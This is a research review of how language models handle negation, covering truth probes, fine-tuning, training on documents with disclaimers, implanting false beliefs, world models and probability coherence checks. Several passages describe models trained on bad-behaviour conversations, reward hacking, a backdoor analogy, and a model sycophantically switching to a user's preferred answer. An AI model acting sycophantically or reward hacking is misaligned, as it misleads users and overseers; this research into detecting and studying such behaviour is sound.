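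In the transfer test mentioned earlier, Laubrock applied a probe trained on affirmative statements to negated ones. The base models' d′ scores were −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, and rose to 0.69 and 3.05 after fine-tuning. Laubrock interprets the base models' truth direction as recording whether the city and country belong together, without accounting for the negation.

Both results can hold for the same activations because the geometry has two directions. A probe trained only on negated statements can separate the true ones from the false ones along the polarity-dependent direction, even if the model has no general truth direction. The transferred probe succeeds only if the general direction is the stronger of the two. So the polarity-dependent direction was stronger than the general one in the base models and weaker after fine-tuning. The perfect accuracy of the probes trained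 on negated statements doesn't show whether the general direction was weak or absent.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a parallel result in models trained to answer truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. A truth probe fitted on conversations with allies, where truth and answer always coincide, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, at the same layer, had an AUROC of 1.000. The equivalent for negation would be a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together. Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B make it plausible that such a probe would succeed in Apertus and OLMo 2, but Laubrock does not report one.

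It is also unclear what determined the base models' answers. In Apertus, the transferred probe and the answers were both reversed, which is consistent with a model that answers by whether the city and country belong together. In OLMo 2, the probe was reversed but the answers were better than chance. When the statement came before the question, the base models' scores fell to −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus, while the fine-tuned versions still scored 3.42 and 4.54. Laubrock did not test whether the answers varied with the probe's output from one statement to the next.

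### Where fine-tuning makes the difference

To locate the change, Laubrock combined the lower layers of the base model with the upper layers of the fine-tuned one, and vice versa. This technique, called model stitching, can work here without adjustment because both versions come from the same weights. On the 300 pairs used for this test, the maximum d′ was 4.15. An Apertus hybrid with 8 base layers below 24 fine-tuned ones still scored 4.15. With 12 base layers it scored 1.33, and with 16 it scored −0.94, as badly as the base model. The OLMo 2 hybrid scored 3.76 with 8 base layers and 0.38 with 16.

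The change therefore depends mainly on layers 9 to 16 of 32. If the base model had formed a usable verdict by layer 16 and only misused it later, the fine-tuned upper layers should have been able to use it, but they could not. "Readout" here has to include much of the middle of the network, well before the late attention layers where Zhou and colleagues found their shortcut.

Activation patching then showed which positions in the prompt carried the improvement. Laubrock ran both versions on the same prompt and copied the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model, at one layer and one group of positions at a time. The table shows the percentage of the difference between the two versions that this transferred in OLMo 2.

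| Layer | Activations at the statement | Activations after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 36 |
| 12 | 82 | 37 |
| 14 | 67 | 52 |
| 16 | 33 | 97 |

Replacing the base model's layer 12 activations at the statement alone with those from the fine-tuned model corrected most of its wrong answers, although every later layer was unchanged. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the new representation. This also held when the statement came before the question, so the new representation did not depend on the question coming first. Failure to use a correct representation therefore explains only part of OLMo 2's errors on negated statements.

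Apertus fits the description better. Patching in its fine-tuned activations at the statement transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while patching in those at the later answer instruction and the word "Answer:" transferred 96% by layer 10. When the statement was placed first, its activations transferred none. But activations after the statement already contain information from it that earlier layers carried forward, so patching shows where the difference is at a given layer, not where the model computed it. Laubrock did not test replacing the statement activations at all lower layers at once, which could have separated the two.

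The activations at the statement also transferred less in the two Gemma models than in OLMo 2, at most 45% in the larger Gemma model and 19% in the smaller one. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network onward.

### What the fine-tuning data contained

Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for tasks that might have taught the models to judge negated statements. The 939,344 conversations used for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge something true or false, mostly factual claims. From a sample of about a tenth of the Apertus data, Laubrock estimated that the full set of 3.7 million conversations included roughly 2,300 such requests. These were mostly about mathematical statements, with written reasoning and often with negations. Laubrock found no requests to judge whether a text was written by a person or an AI, and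 on that task post-training made answers worse on average.

This pattern fits the idea that practice with true-or-false questions caused the improvement, but it is based on two datasets and a search for set phrases, which misses requests worded differently. The same data also contain many mathematical and reasoning tasks, which could also have caused the improvement by teaching a model to read questions precisely.

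A training experiment shows that a small number of examples could be enough. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of who had written a news article. With correct labels, d′ on new articles was 4.28, compared with 0.13 with random labels. The models trained on correct labels did worse than chance on chat messages (−0.58), where the signs of AI writing were different. This experiment concerned authorship, so settling the cause for negation would require repeating the fine-tuning without the true-or-false tasks.

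If those tasks are the cause, the benefit might not extend much beyond them. Three of the six post-trained models in this study achieved the maximum score for ranking negated statements, yet Yoon and colleagues found that recent models repeat their original answer in 37 to 71% of cases when a question is negated. Success at judging a statement evidently does not guarantee success at finding an alternative to "Madrid".

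### Models of the same size on both sides

Of the four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two ranked the negated statements perfectly, one ranked them weakly, and one ranked them backwards. As in the Llama comparisons, parameter count alone cannot determine the threshold.

Training compute does no better. The next table uses the formula from the first section for the three models in this group whose developers publish their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the token counts for OLMo 3, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives those for Apertus.

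| Base model | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (operations) | d′ of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 0.80 |
| OLMo 3 7B | about 6 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | about 19 | 9.1 × 10²³ | −0.88 |

Apertus used more than three times as much compute as OLMo 3 but had the worst result. Some of that compute went to images and audio, which were part of its last 4 trillion training tokens, and its original text covered more than 1,000 languages. Even without those last 4 trillion tokens, Apertus used nearly three times as much compute as OLMo 3.

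The kind of text may matter more. Laubrock suggests that Qwen3 and OLMo 3 could already judge negated statements because their pre-training included material resembling instructions. Ettinger and colleagues confirm that they added instruction data and written reasoning to a late, 100-billion-token stage of OLMo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. They did not test whether this affected negation. The base models in this comparison therefore had different kinds of training, and OLMo 3 may have received some of the practice during base training that Apertus got only afterwards.

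## What models learn from claims marked as false

Fine-tuning can teach a model to judge negated statements correctly, as it did with Apertus and OLMo 2. This is separate from what a model learns when its training text denies a claim. When the denial is in the prompt, the model can combine the claim with "not" as it works out its answer. Training on a denial instead changes the model's parameters slightly, and the model must later answer without that text in its prompt.

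In *Negation Neglect* (May 2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues trained models on documents with prominent warnings that their content was false. The models then answered questions as if the content were true, although they mostly rejected it when given the same documents in a prompt.

### Six false claims with disclaimers

Mayne and colleagues made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim they generated roughly 10,000 varied documents that treated it as true, a method known as synthetic document fine-tuning. They then added disclaimers several sentences long before and after each document, one of which called the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". In a stronger version, they also added denials before and after every sentence that mentioned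 the claim.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each claim and asked it 50 questions of four types. Some were open-ended, some asked the model to fill in a blank, and some checked whether it had only learned to repeat the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true, averaged over the six claims. It measures the model's behaviour, not its internal states. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token.

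| Condition | Belief rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2.5 |
| Negated documents in the prompt, no training | 15.3 |
| Trained on documents without negations | 92.4 |
| Trained on negated documents | 88.6 |
| Trained on negated documents that also gave the true facts | 39.9 |

The disclaimers lowered the belief rate by less than 4 percentage points, and repeating them around every relevant sentence made little difference. When the model read the documents in its prompt, the rate rose by about 13 points, so the model understood them well but not perfectly. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also neglected the negations after training.

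### Corrections and negation inside the sentence

Adding the true facts, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, helped much more than denial alone, though it helped least with the more plausible claims. Corrections may work better because they give the model something to store in place of the false claim.

Mayne and colleagues also wrote new documents that put the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". They tested two claims this way, and the belief rates were 0% and 7%. Models can therefore learn a negated fact from training text. However, the new documents differ in more than the position of the negation. They describe Sheeran's victory as a myth, while the documents with disclaimers still describe it at length as a real event. Even in the version with repeated denials, the sentences about the victory are affirmative. The results are consistent with models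 learning what each sentence asserts and ignoring nearby sentences that call it false.

The 7% came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, is a dentist. After training on documents that denied this, the model denied it in open-ended answers but still filled in blanks with "dentist". It had learned that the claim was false, but it had also learned to associate the name with the profession, much as BERT associates "robin" with "bird". When Mayne and colleagues repeated the training without rewarding the model for predicting words related to dentistry, the belief rate fell to 1.6%.

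### Fiction, low probability and bad behaviour

The failure extends beyond denials. Mayne and colleagues tried four other qualifiers, including labels marking the claim as fiction and statements that it had a 3% chance of being true. The belief rate of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 12.0% to more than 97% in every version.

They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each preceded by a warning that the model should not respond this way. The model then misbehaved about as often as one trained without the warning, especially on questions similar to the training conversations. Some other models did not misbehave at comparable rates. In an online discussion of these results, the researcher Ivanov estimated the effect at roughly 20 to 80% for behaviours, compared with more than 90% for facts in the main experiment. One of the paper's authors suggested that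 a warning may limit how far bad behaviour spreads to other situations without stopping the model from learning it.

### Why the denial does not last

Training reduces the model's prediction error on the negated documents, and the model could achieve this in two ways. It could store Sheeran's victory as a fact to use in any context, or it could learn to predict the victory only after a disclaimer. Because every document has a disclaimer, training on them does little to favor the second.

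Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to predict documents that deny a claim and still treat the claim as false. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in two phases, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, the training data combined documents that repeatedly denied the claim with 150 questions about it. The answers came from the original model and either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The trained model still rejected the claim, and it had also learned to predict the documents well. Its average error on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the questions.

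In the second phase, Mayne and colleagues removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone. The belief rate rose quickly, and it rose most for the most plausible claims. They conclude that models have an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true, meaning that training favours this solution over others that fit the data. The equal errors suggest that the documents barely distinguish the two solutions, but don't explain why training moves from one to the other. The paper leaves the origin of the bias open.

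*We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* compares negation neglect to a leaky backdoor. A backdoor makes a model behave in a certain way only when a trigger, such as a password, is in the prompt. Researchers usually include training examples without the trigger to show the model what to do when it is absent. The 150 questions served the same purpose, and the model's denials faded once the questions were removed.

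A short experiment that Mayne and colleagues left out of the paper also fits this explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. This prevented the model from taking up the claim at all, presumably because it could copy the claim from the paragraph and no longer had to store it to predict the rest of the text.

### A replication and a remedy

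*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) replicated the effect in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the content as false. The first two columns cover claims from Mayne and colleagues' study. The others are averages over invented novelists and over invented entities from 50 fields.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 novelists | 50 entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
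| Documents without negations | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with disclaimers | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Documents without negations, with Goggles | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

Goggles is a set of small networks that change the training updates instead of the text. Penman first gave a copy of the model the documents, told it they were fictional, and recorded its answers. The networks then learned to adjust each update so that a model trained on the documents alone would give similar answers. Once trained, the networks also worked on documents about new subjects.

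The model's resistance to the Sheeran claim lasted for all 656 training steps, whereas the denials in Mayne and colleagues' experiment faded. The comparison is not quite fair, because Goggles was in use throughout those steps and the 150 questions were not. Still, Penman's result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can store a claim together with the information that it is fictional, although ordinary training on labelled text doesn't lead it to do so.

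### Objections to the training method

All these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. Where a layer normally multiplies its input by a matrix W₀, the adapted layer uses

W₀ + BA,

where A and B are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 64 means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Perhaps such a small correction can change what a model tends to answer, but not its deeper knowledge of what is real. Mayne and colleagues got stable results across ranks up to 64, the highest that their training service allowed. They agree that someone should try training all the parameters.

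The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may matter too. Pre-training typically makes smaller updates and mixes many subjects, so a model might learn disclaimers better under those conditions. Penman found the same neglect at two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, though with different claims and training lengths. Dumas has released 24 adapters for base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained at different learning rates, which other researchers could use to study this more systematically. Training length also matters. Ivanov notes that the effect was weaker for repeated negations when Mayne and colleagues trained for fewer steps.

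### How models tell fiction from fact

If models ignored every label in their training data, they should believe that Harry Potter is real. One possible reason they don't is that pre-training includes many other documents that discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films. Mayne and colleagues saw something similar in an unpublished run where half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. One author recalls that the belief rate for the more outlandish claims ended up near 0%.

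Models can also treat a story as fiction without being told it is false. One author trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about a magnitude 9 earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning but then attributed it to the film *San Andreas*. Adding negations to the documents did not noticeably increase this, so the model seems to have relied on the story's content rather than the negations.

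Retracted scientific papers may be a natural example of negation neglect, since journals often leave the text unchanged and add only a notice. In early trials, the researchers found cases in which a model gave a retracted paper's conclusions when answering a relevant question, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. These cases are hard to interpret because the training data may also include a copy of the paper from before the retraction.

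Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few documents like theirs to learn what the disclaimers in them imply. They ran one small test of this, teaching a model about other negated claims, and got mixed or negative results. In an informal follow-up, gabeorosan found that naming a fiction author or a credible expert in the disclaimer seemed to work better than a plain denial. After another user objected that a single claim couldn't show this, gabeorosan attributed most of the difference to phrasing and to the model learning to reject that one claim.

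### Whether people do the same

People are also more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small-study effects, which can come from publication bias, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. It cites research in which the explicit label "false" eliminated the effect, although a note that fact-checkers disputed the statement had little impact. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) also found that warnings reduced the effect.

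The human effect looks much weaker than the one in models and much easier to prevent with a clear label, but the experiments differed in two ways. People did not read 10,000 documents about each statement, and they were unlikely to know whether most of the statements were true, whereas the models rejected the Sheeran claim before training.

### How deeply models hold implanted claims

A high belief rate could mean that a model is only acting as if it believes a claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false claims, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, using documents without disclaimers. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model applied each claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true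 statements.

Most claims did well in the first two kinds of test. The belief rate fell only slightly when Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. A model merely told to pretend the claim was true did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B. In one case, it considered 350°F, acknowledged this was common advice, and still chose 450°F.

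Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its answers therefore lacked the consistency that belief requires.

Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The results were similar when a persuasive prompt supplied the claims, even though the model often abandoned those claims when challenged, so the probes' classifications did not predict how firmly the model would hold a claim. Slocum and colleagues then trained new probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths in Llama 3.1 8B. These detected most of the claims but missed the most plausible ones, which were all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three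 of the five dated before. Detecting a claim with a probe does not necessarily show that the model rejects it, since the probe may respond to quirks of the synthetic documents.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief more directly. They translated activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the prompt contained a false claim, but not after the model had trained on documents supporting that claim. They still appeared for other false claims. Part of the contrast could come from the text used, because when a model didn't act on a claim, the researchers gave it answers that another model had written. But they got similar results from the prompt alone.

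They also showed that training can change how a model treats claims in a prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many claims, each document beginning with its claim in a special tag. They then put new claims in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Terms such as "false" also became rare in the activations.

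Direct questions can exaggerate how much a stored claim influences a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false content about capital cities. The models gave the false answer to 95.8–100% of direct questions, but in a card game that depended on these facts, they made choices matching the false content only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Slocum and colleagues' models used the claims they were trained on in other tasks far more often, perhaps because the training documents were more varied. In Slocum and colleagues' own tests, more varied documents hardly affected direct answers but greatly increased use of the claim in other tasks.

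Implanting a belief about how to behave may be harder still. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from behaving badly in other ways after it learned to reward hack, but they did not.

### Two capabilities in one model

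Qwen3.5-397B-A17B rejected most of the claims when it read the denials in a prompt, but accepted most of the claims after training on the same text. Its size was the same in both cases, so no single size threshold can describe how it handles negation. Reading a denial correctly and learning from one are different capabilities, and the second depends on both the model and where the denial appears.

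There is also little evidence that larger models avoid this training problem. The neglect appeared in models with 8, 35 and 397 billion parameters, although differences in training data and scoring prevent a precise comparison. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims took hold at least as deeply in larger models, which suggests that the ability to learn from documents grows at least as fast as any tendency to doubt them. They did not vary disclaimers along with size, so larger models might still make better use of a warning. Testing this would require training models of several sizes from one family on the same negated documents, then comparing each model's belief rate after training with its rate when the documents are only in the prompt.

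## What negation tests show about beliefs and world models

There are good reasons to doubt that correct negation marks the onset of a world model. A small network trained only on a board game represents the board, although it has no word for "not", so a system may have a world model without being able to handle negation. And a language model could answer many negated questions correctly without a world model, just by learning which words are opposites.

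### A board model without a word for "not"

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a GPT-style model that learned to continue lists of moves with legal ones without being given the board. A single move can turn over discs in several directions, so working out which moves are legal generally requires knowing the current position.

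Probes could recover the board position from the model's activations. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), when the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to suit it, which confirms that the model was using the representation.

Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT did worse than nonlinear ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player to move, not what colour it is. A linear probe for "black" would have to read the same direction one way on Black's turns and the opposite way on White's. Truth probes have a similar problem with polarity. In both cases the activations contain the information, but the probe is set up to read it in the wrong form. When discs were labelled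 by whether they belonged to the player to move, simple vector arithmetic was enough to control Othello-GPT's moves.

The result holds across several network designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy.

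Othello-GPT would fail any negation test because its vocabulary consists of moves, so failing such a test is weak evidence that a model has no world model. Apertus may be a counterexample even if the argument is limited to models trained on language. Its base version judged affirmative statements about cities almost perfectly but ranked the negated ones backwards. Unless its judgments only reflected how strongly the names are associated, the model had stored where the cities are but could not apply "not" to that information.

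Othello is a tiny world, though, and the list of moves determines its whole state. The experiments show that training on sequences can produce a world model, but they don't show how much of the real world a language model represents.

### Correct negation without a world model

A model that has learned to pair "not alive" with "dead" and "not open" with "closed" can answer some negated questions without a general operation for negation. On a two-choice test such as NeQA, it doesn't need these pairs, because it can choose the option it would reject if the question weren't negated. The table lists several shortcuts and the test items that would expose them.

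| Shortcut | Items that expose it |
|---|---|
| Stock opposites, such as "dead" for "not alive" | Invented words, or categories with three or more members, where "not" has no single opposite |
| Reversing the association score after "not" | False statements with a strong association, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and their negations |
| Switching the answer whenever "not" appears | Double negations, and sentences in which "not" applies to only one part |
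| Patterns learned for particular topics | Topics and sentence forms that were absent from training |

Invented words are the cleanest control for stock opposites, but they leave nothing to check the statement against, as in Tariq and colleagues' experiment. A test can avoid this problem by supplying facts about the invented things. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) does this in a study of probability judgments. One prompt describes a fictional textile plant and several news sources with different records of accuracy, then asks how likely the plant is to close. A model that answers such questions well must have worked out something about the situation, but only the one in the prompt.

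A test of what a model has stored about the real world must use real subjects, ideally ones that did not appear in any true-or-false examples used in its post-training. Few developers publish those examples, so outsiders can check for this overlap in only a few models.

A lookup table could not easily pass all of these tests, since nobody could have stored entries for invented words in advance. But passing would reveal little about the kind of world model involved. To judge "A robin is not a bird", a model needs one fixed fact and a way to reverse a true-or-false judgment, whereas Othello-GPT has to track a board that changes with every move. A list of unconnected facts goes beyond word association, so it would count as a world model in that sense, but a minimal one. Simple negation tests can't distinguish it from a richer model that predicts what else would change if one of the facts were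 different.

### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, who found that Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on negated statements, also propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). A representation can meet these conditions to different degrees, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

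| Condition | What it requires | What an affirmative and negated pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer | Whether the readings stay accurate where association gives the wrong verdict |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically or obey the rules of probability | Whether the two readings are opposite |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | Only whether the method survives a change of polarity |
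| Use | The model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | Nothing, unless researchers change the representation and observe the output |

Negation is mainly a test of coherence. It also helps test accuracy, though less than it might seem. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being "believed by most Westerners" or easy to verify online. Adding negated statements separates one such property, association, from truth. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the others to be harder to separate.

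Coherence requires more than opposite readings for a statement and its negation. The same method should also work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and give the same result for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". We can test coherence without knowing the answer. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1.

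### Measuring how far a pair is from coherent

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.8 and its negation a probability of 0.5. Exactly one is true, so the two probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3. Someone who could bet against the model at these odds would be guaranteed a profit. They would sell it one ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and another for 50 cents that pays a dollar if it is false. They would collect $1.30 and pay out $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

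The simplest measure of the violation is the distance of p + r from 1, here 0.3. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a measure that gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1:

V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)].

V is the profit that a trader could guarantee by correcting the forecasts in a market with a standard logarithmic pricing rule. For p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the square roots sum to about 0.949 and V is about 0.105, roughly ten times the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. The trader would do best by moving the forecasts to 2/3 for the statement and 1/3 for its negation.

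The two measures can differ on how serious an error is. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. Giving a 1% chance to something that should have an 11% chance is a large mistake for anyone betting on it.

### Violations in forecasts and classifications

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested two OpenAI models on 175 pairs of forecasting questions. One pair asked whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and whether half or fewer will be. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used classification questions with exactly three possible labels. Some asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, and Jev, a commercial model that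 returns probabilities instead of text.

| Model | Questions | Average distance of p + r from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Forecasts | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | Forecasts | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the first word | Classification | 0.293 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability stated in the answer | Classification | 0.122 |
| Jev | Classification | 0.064 |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo, missing by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of pairs compared with 52.6%. On Paleka and colleagues' stricter test, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of pairs from prediction markets and 52% of pairs based on news articles.

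The strongest recent models have nearly solved this simple check. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* that GPT-5 followed the rule almost perfectly. Potash tested seven models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When the options covered all the possibilities, each model's probabilities typically summed to within 0.02 of 1.

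Qwen3.8-27B's results depend heavily on the readout. Both rows of the table cover the same model and questions, but the errors were more than twice as large when Li and colleagues used the probability of the first word. On that measure, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

When the denial listed the other two labels, as in "either neutral or contradiction", instead of using "not", the average error rose to 0.343, so the word "not" was not the main cause. A model can fail a negation check because of a problem that has little to do with negation.

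### Why passing the sum test is weak evidence

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, as Paleka and colleagues point out. With three labels, so does a model that always gives 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X", although its answers contain no information about the item. A confidently wrong model that gives a falsehood 0.99 and its denial 0.01 also passes, because the two probabilities sum to 1. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that models that seem to become more coherent with scale may partly be getting "more confidently degenerate".

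Negation errors also do not reliably predict accuracy. Across Paleka and colleagues' forecasters, the correlation between negation errors and forecasting error was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions but −0.36 on the news questions. Errors on a check of conditional probabilities correlated much more strongly with forecasting error, at 0.92 and 0.71 respectively.

Reducing a model's negation errors does not reliably reduce its other errors. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question first, then answer both together. The share of negation pairs with large errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share of paraphrased questions with large errors rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make each more consistent with the forecast for its negation. This reduced negation errors but did not reliably improve accuracy or other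 kinds of consistency.

Harder rules of probability still expose errors in models that pass the simple one. Potash tested the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where z runs over the possible states of something the model has to infer. In the textile example, z is whether one news source is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 for "careful" and 0.742 for "careless", and the chance that the plant closes is 0.114 in the first case and 0.374 in the second. The overall probability should therefore be

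0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the ones implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had an average error equivalent to about 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. In four of the seven models, Potash detected inconsistencies that persisted when the questions were reworded, though GPT-6.1 Sol's were small. Longer reasoning did not make a model's answers more coherent. Within every model, less coherent answers also tended to be less accurate, so coherence checks can help identify unreliable answers even when nobody knows the right ones.

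Jev was also more coherent on easy checks than on hard ones. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation nearly summed to 1, but when Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, the probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that forecasts about stock returns became less coherent when the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant details could increase the incoherence tenfold.

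These tests examine a model's answers, not the internal representation that Herrmann and Levinstein's condition concerns. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing that condition by applying rules of probability to statements that a probe had identified as beliefs. The results were exactly coherent in at most 0.206% of cases. But the test allowed an error of only one in a hundred million, so this figure doesn't show how large the typical violation was.

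### Truth directions across subjects

Uniformity requires one method of reading truth to work on every subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but they did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) in two settings that involved lying.

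In the sycophancy setting, the model answered a science or mathematics question, then was asked it again by a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which the model switched to the user's answer and matching cases in which it did not.

In the other setting, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked whether the model was doing as the user expected would score near 1. A score close to 0.5 suggests the probes tracked neither consistently.

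A probe trained on all of these settings did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one subject finds a mixture of them. This would explain why some researchers report a general truth direction while others report several unrelated ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements also recovers a general direction. But Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new kinds of deception.

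Post-training made the problem with sycophancy worse. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.62 in the post-trained version. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, however, post-training corrected the probe's ranking of negated statements. The models and probes differ, but these results suggest that the same stage of training can improve coherence while reducing uniformity. Better results on negation therefore don't guarantee that a probe will work when a user has a stake in the answer.

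### When the wording or the context changes

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether probes could still detect whether a statement is true when it looks unusual. They added typos, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so no failure could be due to a probe having learned only the original wording.

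On simple statements, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their performance fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, which Haller and colleagues measured by the probability the model assigned to them. The standardised slope of this decline, where 0 means that unusual wording makes no difference, ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the ten models. Some of the decline may come from typos that make a statement hard for anyone to understand, rather than from a weakness in the models. Size also helped slightly when Haller and colleagues used the models' own true-or-false answers instead of a probe.

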